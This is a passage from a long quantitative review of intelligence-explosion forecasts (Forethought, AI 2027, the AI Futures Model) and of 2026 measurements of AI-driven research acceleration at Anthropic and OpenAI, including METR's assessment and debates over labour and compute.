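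|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 days | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 28 days | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 9 days | 4.9 | 3.9 |

The choice makes little difference. If a year of research produces methods worth 5 OOMs, the model finished by the end of that year will include about 4 of them, and a model with all 5 will follow two to three months later. But this calculation assumes that the automated researchers keep up their pace without being replaced by better ones. If progress depends on each generation of AI building the next, a slow training run delays the research as well as the final product.

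Forethought modelled that case in two ways. In the first, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which the lab uses to halve the length of its training runs instead of making its models smarter, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer. Five doublings is roughly right if r is 2.5. At Forethought's overall median r of 1.2, the pace takes about 20 doublings of software to double, so one more makes little difference. Retraining matters most in the extreme scenarios. If the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, retraining means it takes two doublings instead.

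The second model is a spreadsheet in which full automation arrives when software progress is already about ten times faster than in 2025. The lab puts half its compute into research and half into continuously retraining its AI. Forethought measured how long the model took to reach infinite capability. This is a stand-in for the end of the explosion, since real software would hit its limits first.

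| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the explosion take two to three times as long. With 100-day runs, Forethought concludes that the explosion would be unlikely to finish within ten months. Even these rows are optimistic by Forethought's later estimates, because at its median labour exponent of 0.3, the pace can't double in fewer than 3.3 doublings of software, however high r is. That rules out the lower two rows. But a steady tenfold pace would be enough for Aschenbrenner's 5 OOMs, which need much less than infinite progress.

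The two models give different results because the spreadsheet starts with long training runs and fast research together. If AI takes over research gradually, a lab has time to shorten its runs as the pace rises, and the delay is closer to 20%. The pace inside AI companies is already rising gradually, which fits this case better than a sudden switch. In Forethought's later simulation, adding retraining changed the probabilities of a fast explosion by no more than two percentage points. This is partly because the same rule softens slowdowns, when a lab can return to longer runs, and partly because the simulation's initial speed-up already allows for training time.

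Some improvements don't require training a new model from scratch. Between training runs, labs can improve the automated researchers through better fine-tuning, tools and ways of running the finished model. Forethought thinks large gains of this kind could allow a very fast intelligence explosion, and Aschenbrenner suggests that one might begin with a new form of reinforcement learning worth a couple of orders of magnitude. But Forethought also expects that these gains may diminish steeply when the underlying model stays the same, so it is uncertain how far a lab could go without a new base model.

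## What do the full quantitative models predict?

A full model combines the quantities estimated so far (the initial speed-up, the returns r, the labour exponent p and the distance to the limits) to project progress over time. Tom Davidson led work on two of the best-known models, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's group built two more.

### Models built to date AGI

Davidson's first model, from 2023, starts with an estimate of how much training compute AI would need to do everything a person can, anchored on the human brain. As the AI Futures Project describes it, the model splits research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective compute grows. A key input is the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of the tasks and AI that can do all of them. The model uses a version of Jones's equation to calculate software efficiency from labour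 and experiment compute. Multiplying software efficiency by training compute gives effective compute, and as that rises, AI automates more tasks.

With Davidson's settings, this model predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the model predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's GATE, which builds the same approach into a model of the whole economy, gives 2034 at its median settings.

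Both models continue past full automation, but according to the AI Futures Project, neither set of modellers claims to handle that stage well. The models are more useful for the years before full automation, because they include hardware research and partial automation.

### Forethought's simulation

Forethought's 2025 simulation, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, starts where those models are weakest, on the day full automation gives a company 900 times the research labour. The stock of chips never grows again, so any further labour has to come from better software. Four inputs determine the result:

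| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to effective limits, in years of total AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Labour exponent, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden add a ceiling to Jones's equation. Each time software doubles, r falls by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero exactly at the ceiling. They concede that this assumption could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse far from the ceiling because further gains need huge experiments, or they might hold up until software is within one order of magnitude of it.

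The simulation repeatedly draws its inputs at random from their ranges and counts how often progress reaches a given amount. In about 60% of runs, at least three years of total AI progress happen in one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years do. In about 40% of runs, three years of progress happen within four months.

Aschenbrenner's 5 OOMs correspond to five years of progress as Forethought measures it, which falls between the two published thresholds. Interpolating between them gives a chance of around 40%, so on this model his claim is plausible but somewhat less likely than not.

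To illustrate such gains, Forethought uses Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that 6 orders of magnitude more effective compute would give a lab about 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. A lab that began with 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts would then have 30 million, each well beyond any human expert.

### The median case, step by step

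Setting all four inputs to their medians shows how the model works. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, measured by the research labour it supplies. An eightfold speed-up cuts that to 11.4 days. The parameters r and p then set how long each doubling takes compared with the last. At their medians, the second doubling takes 3.4% less time than the first. If the ceiling is 88 doublings away, r then drops by 1.2/88, or 0.014, and the calculation repeats.

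| Doubling | r at its start | Time it takes | Months since full automation | OOMs gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.20 | 11.4 days | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 5th | 1.15 | 10.1 days | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 10th | 1.08 | 9.0 days | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 16th | 1.00 | 8.6 days | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 20th | 0.94 | 8.7 days | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| 30th | 0.80 | 11.7 days | 9.4 | 3.8 |
| 35th | 0.74 | 15.8 days | 11.7 | 4.4 |
| 40th | 0.67 | 24.2 days | 15.1 | 5.0 |

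Progress speeds up for five months, peaks at nearly 11 times the old pace, and then slows. After 12 months software has doubled about 35 times. That is almost nine years of progress at the old rate of four doublings a year, or 4.4 OOMs at 0.5 OOMs a year. Reaching the essay's 5 OOMs takes 15 months instead of 12.

The conversion is slightly imprecise. Forethought counts each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of labour, so 35 doublings could also mean about 17.5 doublings of training efficiency, or 5.3 OOMs. The results differ because a doubling every three months is slightly faster than the half an OOM per year that Forethought attributes to software. On either count, the median case is close to the essay's figure, with an average speed-up of about nine compared with Aschenbrenner's ten.

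The median distance to the ceiling is 11 years of progress, which converts to 88 doublings of labour. A footnote in the paper uses a rate of four doublings a year, which would give 44, but those are doublings of effective compute, and each counts as two doublings of labour. The published odds support 88. Ten years of total progress takes 80 doublings, so if the limits were only 24 to 64 doublings away, as the footnote's rate implies, no run could reach it, yet about a fifth of them do. With a ceiling at 44, the median case would manage 26 doublings in the year, or 3.3 OOMs.

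### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time, with the others at their medians, gives a different total for the first year:

| Input changed | OOMs at the low end | OOMs at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up (2× or 32×) | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Returns r (0.4 or 3.6) | 1.0 | 11 (reaches the ceiling) |
| Distance to limits (6 or 16 years) | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Labour exponent p (0.15 or 0.6) | 4.3 | 4.5 |

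The initial speed-up and r affect the results most. The ceiling on software progress matters less over a single year, although a run can achieve ten years of progress only if software has room to improve by ten orders of magnitude. The labour exponent hardly matters once the initial speed-up is fixed, because it affects only how quickly the pace of progress changes, and at r = 1.2 the pace changes very little.

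Forethought draws the four inputs independently. But the initial speed-up and r both depend on how much labour matters relative to chips, so if chips matter more, both should be lower. Including this correlation would probably make very slow and very fast outcomes more common.

The largest assumption, which is not among the four inputs, is that labour can substitute for chips without limit. In the median case, software supplies more than 30 billion times as much labour after a year as on the first day, while the chips stay the same. If additional labour stopped helping after the initial eightfold jump, the year would bring only about 11 doublings, or 1.4 OOMs. Most of the gain in the median case therefore comes from the feedback loop, which depends on labour and chips remaining good substitutes over a range nobody has observed.

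Forethought estimates that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as today, could possibly be more than ten times as fast, and won't be thirty times as fast without a major paradigm change. It calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the specific numbers.

### The AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland used a series of milestones instead of extrapolating software efficiency. They estimated how long people alone would need to get from each milestone to the next on a fixed supply of chips, then divided those times by how much AI would speed up the work.

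The series starts with a superhuman coder, which matches the company's best engineer at coding but works 30 times as fast, and the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has engineers. The superhuman AI researcher does the same for all of AI research. The superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the typical one, on a log scale. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead in every cognitive task.

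If the speed-up grows exponentially across each gap, from a at the start to b at the end, the time needed is

years = (years for people alone) × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

| Gap | Years for people alone | Speed-up, start to end | Years by the formula | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder to AI researcher | 4 | 5× to 25× | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| AI researcher to superintelligent researcher | 19 | 25× to 250× | 0.30 | 0.3 |
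| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250× to 2,000× | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The first line is slightly inaccurate because Kokotajlo and Lifland also allow a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. The medians add up to nine months, but their median for the whole sequence is about a year because any of the gaps could take far longer than its median.

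The fivefold speed-up from a superhuman coder is the product of several guessed factors. The largest, 1.5 to 3 times, is for concentrating resources. If a company today gave its best team all of its chips instead of a fifth, they think the team might go only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. If coding were almost instant, the same team could go about five times as fast. The other factors are for smaller experiments, less waste and richer experiments.

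The same method gave a speed-up of 417 for a superhuman researcher. They rejected that as too high and used the 25 they got from surveys instead. They acknowledge that this is a reason to doubt the 5 as well.

The 19-year figure depends on an estimate of how fast research gets harder. Suppose the field had built up ten years' worth of research by the time AI matched a typical researcher, and people would need five more years to bring AI to the level of the best researchers. That would increase total research by half. The next gap is twice as large on a log scale, so total research must grow by half two more times, from 15 years' worth to about 34, which takes 19 years. If the first step took ten years instead of five, the next would take 60.

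These figures imply an r of about 4 in the first case and 2.3 in the second, well above Forethought's 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they expect higher returns because they give more weight to improvements in researchers' ability, as opposed to increases in their number. At that level of r, each doubling of the speed-up takes about 70% as long as the one before.

The uncertainty grows with each step. The forecast's 80% interval for how long people alone would take to close the last gap runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Its range for the arrival of superintelligence, assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027, runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Three forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, put the middle gap at a year, more than three times the forecast's estimate.

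Forethought converted this forecast into orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, assuming that the typical researcher at a leading lab is about the 1,000th best in the world. On that assumption, the superintelligent AI researcher is 6 OOMs beyond full automation, and superintelligence is perhaps 4 OOMs beyond that. AI 2027's median forecast would then mean 10 OOMs of progress in 13 months, or about 9 in the first year. Progress is faster than that in about 20% of Forethought's own simulation runs.

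### The AI Futures Model

In the group's later AI Futures Model, the explosion is driven mainly by research taste, which is skill at choosing what to work on, selecting experiments and learning from them. The AI Futures Project argues that once AI has automated coding, faster coding helps less and less because the supply of chips limits experiments. Better taste still helps because researchers get more out of each experiment.

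In the model, AI replaces human researchers once its taste is better than theirs. A company's average taste therefore rises slowly while AI is replacing only the weakest researchers, and faster once everyone relies on AI judgement. Research effort, which is an input to Jones's equation, is taste multiplied by the number of experiments the company can run. Progress accelerates through taste alone if each doubling of effective compute raises taste by a larger factor than it raises the difficulty of finding ideas. This is the same test as r > 1, with taste in place of the number of researchers.

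At Lifland's median settings, progress fails this test. With no extra chips and no better coding, each doubling of the speed-up would take 20% longer than the last. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they do so at least as steeply as in AI 2027. Most of the change comes from a new estimate of how fast AI gains taste, which the group based on how quickly AI has moved through the human range in other skills.

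Unlike Forethought's simulation, the model lets the supply of chips keep growing, which prevents some runs from stalling. The outcomes range from a takeoff lasting months to one that stalls until the company gets more compute. With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance of superintelligence within one year of an automated coder (AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff) and a 43% chance within three years.

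Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% because the model leaves out automated chip research and production, and because a lab with abundant labour could turn to research that needs fewer chips. In an August 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, he gave a median of two years and an 80th percentile of about ten.

METR objects that the model depends too much on time horizon, which measures the longest tasks AI can complete by how long they take people. One parameter, which sets whether the trend in time horizon bends upwards, can move the date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This also affects the speed of the explosion, because runs that automate early tend to accelerate more. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have doublings that shorten faster than in AI 2027's median case, about twice the share among all simulations.

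The AI Futures Project partly answered the criticism in an update in summer 2026. It added two ways of estimating when the automated coder will arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up engineers and the other on company revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. The update also began to simulate training runs, which made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower. But early results from P-Zero Research's test of research taste led Lifland to assume that AI's research taste improves faster than he had thought.

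### The predictions side by side

The models' timelines start at different points, and only Forethought reports results in units close to orders of magnitude (OOMs). The table below converts the other models' results using Forethought's estimate that superintelligence is about 10 OOMs beyond full automation.

| Model | Software OOMs in the first year, central case | Chance of 10 OOMs in a year | What drives the result |
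|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's essay | 5 or more | not given | A tenfold pace that lasts all year |
| Forethought, main simulation | 3.5 to 4.5 | about 20% | r starts near 1 and falls; chips fixed |
| Forethought, gradual version | about 4.5 | 32% | r starts at 1.7, with more room to improve |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, AI 2027 | about 9 | just under half | r of 2 to 4; every copy as good as the best researcher |
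| AI Futures Project, Lifland's settings | about 5, including hardware | 26% | Taste improves more slowly; chips keep growing |
| Erdil and Barnett | under 1 | not given | Labour is a poor substitute for experiments |
| Davidson's 2023 model and GATE | not given | not given | Built to date AGI, not the year after it |

The range for the main simulation covers the median case and the middle of the published odds, which is a little lower. The AI Futures figure is the roughest because it spreads 10 OOMs evenly over Lifland's two-year median. Those two years start at the automated coder, before AI has automated research taste, so progress would probably be faster in the year after full automation.

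AI 2027 and Forethought make different predictions mostly because they use different values of r. In Forethought's median case, raising r from 1.2 to 3.6 increases progress within the year to the ceiling of 11 OOMs, while raising the initial speed-up from 8 to 32 increases it only to 6.7 OOMs. Forethought's r is lower partly because it includes several deductions for fixed chips and approaching limits, whereas AI 2027's r is based on a judgement about how long people would take to close one gap.

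Erdil and Barnett's estimate, which uses the elasticity from manufacturing, is the lowest. So whether labour can replace chips affects the estimates more than any of the differences among the models that assume it can. The AI Futures Model and Forethought's simulation give similar results, which mildly supports the middle of the range because one relies on research taste and the other on software efficiency. But both use Jones's equation and a good deal of judgement.

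Recent work by growth economists adds no row to the table, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and Trammell's paper both question the use of constant exponents. That concern applies to every model here that has constant exponents, and most directly to Forethought's, because its labour grows by a factor of billions.

### What the models leave out

Forethought's simulation assumes smooth trends, so it leaves out sudden breaks. Superhuman researchers might find a new paradigm that improves AI without much extra effective compute, or the present paradigm might stop yielding progress soon after full automation. Forethought expects its model to understate the chance of both very large and very small outcomes. Kokotajlo and Lifland come closer to including such a break, giving a 30% chance that going from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher is a scientific problem that needs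 new methods. They guess that people without AI help would then need about five years to solve it.

None of these forecasts allows for people deciding to slow down. Forethought assumes that a company never pauses to understand what its AI has built, test whether it is safe or assess legal risk. The AI Futures Project clarified in 2026 that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Even short pauses matter when progress is this fast, and three months of them during the year would cut Forethought's median case from 4.4 OOMs to 3.6.

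Such pauses could also be involuntary. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters adds a 25% chance that, because of steps missing from the model, it takes more than six months to get from an automated coder to AI that beats top experts at nearly every task. Real research has many more stages than the model includes, and some can't overlap.

The effect of partial automation before the starting date is harder to judge. Forethought tested a version in which the boost starts at 10% and rises to its full size over five years. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, at 59%, but the chance of ten years of progress rose from 17% to 32%.

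Forethought attributes the rise to the gradual version's more generous inputs. This version doesn't lower r for progress made before full automation, because it simulates those years directly, and it starts with 3 more OOMs of room for progress. Interpolating again gives a chance of just under half for 5 OOMs in a single year.

Growth in hardware could make progress faster than these models predict. Forethought holds the stock of chips fixed and calls this conservative, since companies would keep buying more. The AI Futures Model includes ordinary growth in chips but not the extra growth from AI speeding up their design and production. Lifland thinks a year might be long enough for automated chip research and production to make a substantial difference.

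## What has been measured inside AI companies so far?

All of these forecasts depend on how much research speeds up as AI does more of it, and two AI companies have recently shared data that partly answers this question. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR what METR called unprecedented access to its internal data. In November, OpenAI published a record of how well its models since 2022 predict text.

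### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. The team neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

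METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where the goal is clear and someone can grade the result. The team was not unanimous, and said it would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

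Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains the method, a statistical technique called item response theory. It places models and benchmarks on a single scale of difficulty, so a model can get a score without taking every test. Anthropic's version includes about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, analysts fit two joined straight lines to the scores over time and divide the later slope by the earlier one.

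METR's main analysis gives a ratio of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in the year to October 2026. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR said most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

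Adding models from all developers lowers the ratio to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may understate what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

The evidence for a lasting change in the rate also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, using only released models, one could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

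METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR lists which kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can check the benchmark estimate, which is uncertain, but they have to trust METR's judgement about the stronger case it implies it saw.

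### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety commitments, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research, rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

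In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and said the true figure could plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

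Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In the amended filing of 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks the observed doubling was already enough to meet it.

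### Is AI the cause?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagree about how much of the gain comes from AI. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and now try far more.

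The blogger nostalgebraist proposes a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores on the public version of the index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Nobody credited AI coding agents for that, since they weren't good enough then. The rate of increase in Anthropic's scores shows a similar one-time doubling in late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later, in which case its progress would continue at the new rate without accelerating further.

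This explanation fits the 1.4 ratio for all developers fairly well, because a company that is catching up speeds up more than the industry as a whole. It is harder to reconcile with METR's view that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025 but AI was the main cause by October 2026. METR's reasons for that view are among the redacted evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The benchmark data can't settle it either, because a fit with two straight lines compares the rates before and after the break but doesn't show whether the later rate is still rising.

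### What a doubling implies about labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast.

She starts from the fact that better software is only part of progress, since training compute also grows. Suppose training compute keeps growing at its old rate and software supplies a share s of normal progress. For the total to double, software has to speed up by a factor of

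(2 − (1 − s)) / s = (1 + s) / s

This is 2.5 if software normally supplies two-thirds of progress and 3 if it supplies half, which matches Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3. Because METR's figure and AI's share of it are uncertain, she widens the range to between 2 and 3.

Next, better software depends on compute for experiments as well as researchers' labour. Cotra gives the two equal weight, so the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Making software progress 2 to 3 times faster therefore takes a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times. Kwa (2026) had estimated that a doubling would take a labour speed-up of only about 3.5 times. His figure is lower mainly because he applied a similar rule directly to the pace of research and development, without Cotra's first step.

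Finally, faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the company needs ever more labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra guesses that the labour speed-up has to be about 10 after several months, and a rough check suggests this is reasonable. If software normally gains 0.5 OOMs a year, half a year at 2.5 times that pace brings an extra 0.375 OOMs, a factor of 2.4. Under Forethought's median estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find, converted to training efficiency, labour has to rise by the same factor to hold the pace. The 6.25-fold speed-up needed at the start then becomes about 15.

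Cotra compares this to a time warp in which every researcher at Anthropic lives through ten days for each day outside. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have given Anthropic the same gain. Her exponent of 0.5 is what Forethought calls α, the exponent for speed, which is higher than the exponent for headcount.

Her 10 can't serve as evidence for an exponent of 0.5, because she assumed that exponent to get it. The separate evidence comes from Anthropic's staff, who said in informal Slack polls in October that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average. If that is true, and software progress is 2.5 to 3 times its old pace, then

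ln(2.5) / ln(12) ≈ 0.37 and ln(3) / ln(12) ≈ 0.44

so the exponent is about 0.4. At 0.5, making software progress ten times faster takes 100 times the labour, and at 0.4 it takes about 320 times. Some of the gap between the two exponents may come from the easy improvements running out, which the simple formula leaves out.

Accounting for METR's uncertainty makes the range much wider. The table assumes that the staff's figure of 12 is correct, and the two ends of each range assume that software supplies two-thirds or half of normal progress.

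| Overall pace, relative to before | Pace of software progress | Labour needed at an exponent of 0.5 | Exponent if labour rose 12-fold | Labour for ten times the software pace, at that exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.5× to 1.6× | 2.1× to 2.6× | 0.15 to 0.19 | 200,000× to 5 million× |
| 2× | 2.5× to 3× | 6.3× to 9× | 0.37 to 0.44 | 180× to 520× |
| 3× | 4× to 5× | 16× to 25× | 0.56 to 0.65 | 35× to 62× |

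METR says none of the results in the table would have surprised it. The 0.167 exponent implied by Aschenbrenner's essay is in the top row.

The figure of 12 is also weak evidence. Staff voted by reacting to a message with an emoji, and METR treats the result as very loose. METR had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff partly because the company counted a missing response as a "no". In a company survey in March, the median reported gain in output was 4 times, and Kwa estimated a gain of 2.5 times for the spring from the amount of code Anthropic's engineers merged. Models improved in the following months, but a rise from 2.5 to 12 would require AI to remove most of the remaining human time.

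METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a controlled experiment, which avoids the problem of self-reports. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment was a pilot on one task with an easily measured goal. Every participant used AI, so it measured the gain from using Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.6, not the total gain from AI that the polls asked about.

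### Did research compute do half the work?

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that experiment compute probably grew a lot. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, each hour of chip time becomes more useful, so a company that wants the most progress for its money should buy more chips for experiments. If Greenblatt's formula holds (with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute) and extra compute has a constant price, the best choice is to multiply experiment compute by K too. Software progress then also speeds up by a factor of K, with 55% of the gain (on a log scale) coming from labour and 45% from compute. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR attributes to AI, which gives 44% for labour and 36% for compute and leaves 20%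 unexplained.

The interviews offer some support. One researcher told METR that code was no longer a bottleneck, and that only ideas and compute still were. Tadepalli thinks this is also why METR found no sign that experiment compute would hold Anthropic back over the next year, since the company can buy more of it.

The result depends on several assumptions, and Tadepalli works out how far each would have to fail:

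- The price of extra compute may rise as a company uses more, because it has to take chips away from training or from customers. To restore AI's share to 80%, the price would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. If labour and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even when the price rises 4-fold.
- Anthropic may have been slow to move chips to experiments. It would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, which Tadepalli finds hard to believe of a company that thinks constantly about its compute.
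- Labour might matter far more than compute, with a weight of about 90%. But companies spend more on research compute than on research staff, which suggests otherwise.

However, we lack the most important number, which is how much Anthropic's use of experiment compute has grown beyond its pre-2025 trend. Only that extra growth can explain an acceleration, since this use was already growing before 2025. Tadepalli infers the extra growth from what a sensible company would do, without data on what Anthropic did. In September, Anthropic published a snapshot of how it divides its compute, but one snapshot isn't enough to calculate a growth rate.

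If Tadepalli is right, much less extra labour is needed to explain the doubling. For software to progress at 2.5 to 3 times the old pace, researchers would need to be only 2.5 to 3 times as productive, instead of the 5.3 to 7.4 times needed with no extra compute. The lower range is close to Kwa's estimate from code but hard to reconcile with the staff polls, because under the same formula a 12-fold rise in labour would speed up software progress 3.9-fold without any extra chips.

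His argument also changes how much we can infer from the doubling about an intelligence explosion. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, automated researchers have much the same chips to work with. A company that speeds up by buying chips for its newly productive staff hasn't shown that it could speed up as much without the extra chips. Kwa makes a related point about the compute that Anthropic's threshold leaves out. If compute grew eightfold in two years while researchers became 3.5 times as productive, research would run 5.1 times as fast, but AI would account for only a doubling.

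### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI has published data on a different stage of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, reports the log-perplexity of its base models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity is the same quantity as the loss in Ho and colleagues' scaling law, so a lower score means better prediction. OpenAI measures it on a fixed sample of its own code that the models did not train on. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model whose mathematical results Pachocki calls groundbreaking about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 gave the correct next token a probability of about 40% on average and the later model about 47%.

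Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined straight lines to the scores of the 13 models OpenAI listed. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Scaling laws would lead one to expect the decline to slow, because each further cut in loss normally takes a larger multiple of compute than the last.

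At the new rate, the loss falls as far in one year as it used to fall in seven. This speed-up doesn't measure algorithmic progress alone, because the loss also falls when a company trains bigger models on more data, and OpenAI's record doesn't separate these causes. The old rate is also unusually low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* on Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI made nearly all its progress in that period through reasoning and other training after the pretraining stage. A return to pretraining after years of neglect would produce a steep fall even without AI researchers. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the record as evidence against the view that pretraining had stopped yielding gains. The record supports that conclusion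 better than it supports a sevenfold speed-up in research.

The measurement may also be unreliable. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, and such a change can shift the loss by itself. OpenAI admits its test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

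Pachocki proposed that companies agree not to pass certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as a limit. He argues that loss misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, and that companies can change it by altering the training setup or the format of the test. A cap on loss would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels.

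His examples show how loosely loss tracks ability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 both score higher than GPT-4.5 despite having a higher loss. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

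The record still helps in judging the explanation that Anthropic was merely late to get the gains from reasoning. Those gains come after pretraining, so they can't explain why OpenAI's pretraining improved faster in 2026. That makes it more likely that something broader is speeding up research at both companies, though Pachocki's data don't show that AI is the cause. He expects more advances, and writes that an avalanche of them in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

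### A doubling against the essay's tenfold

Aschenbrenner's tenfold speedup applies only to algorithmic progress, so it should be compared with the 2.5- to 3-fold speedup in software progress, not with the overall doubling. At his baseline of 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, that speedup gives 1.25 to 1.5 OOMs a year, while the essay's decade of progress in one year requires 5. This conversion assumes that a point on a benchmark index always corresponds to the same amount of effective compute, which nobody has tested for the newest models.

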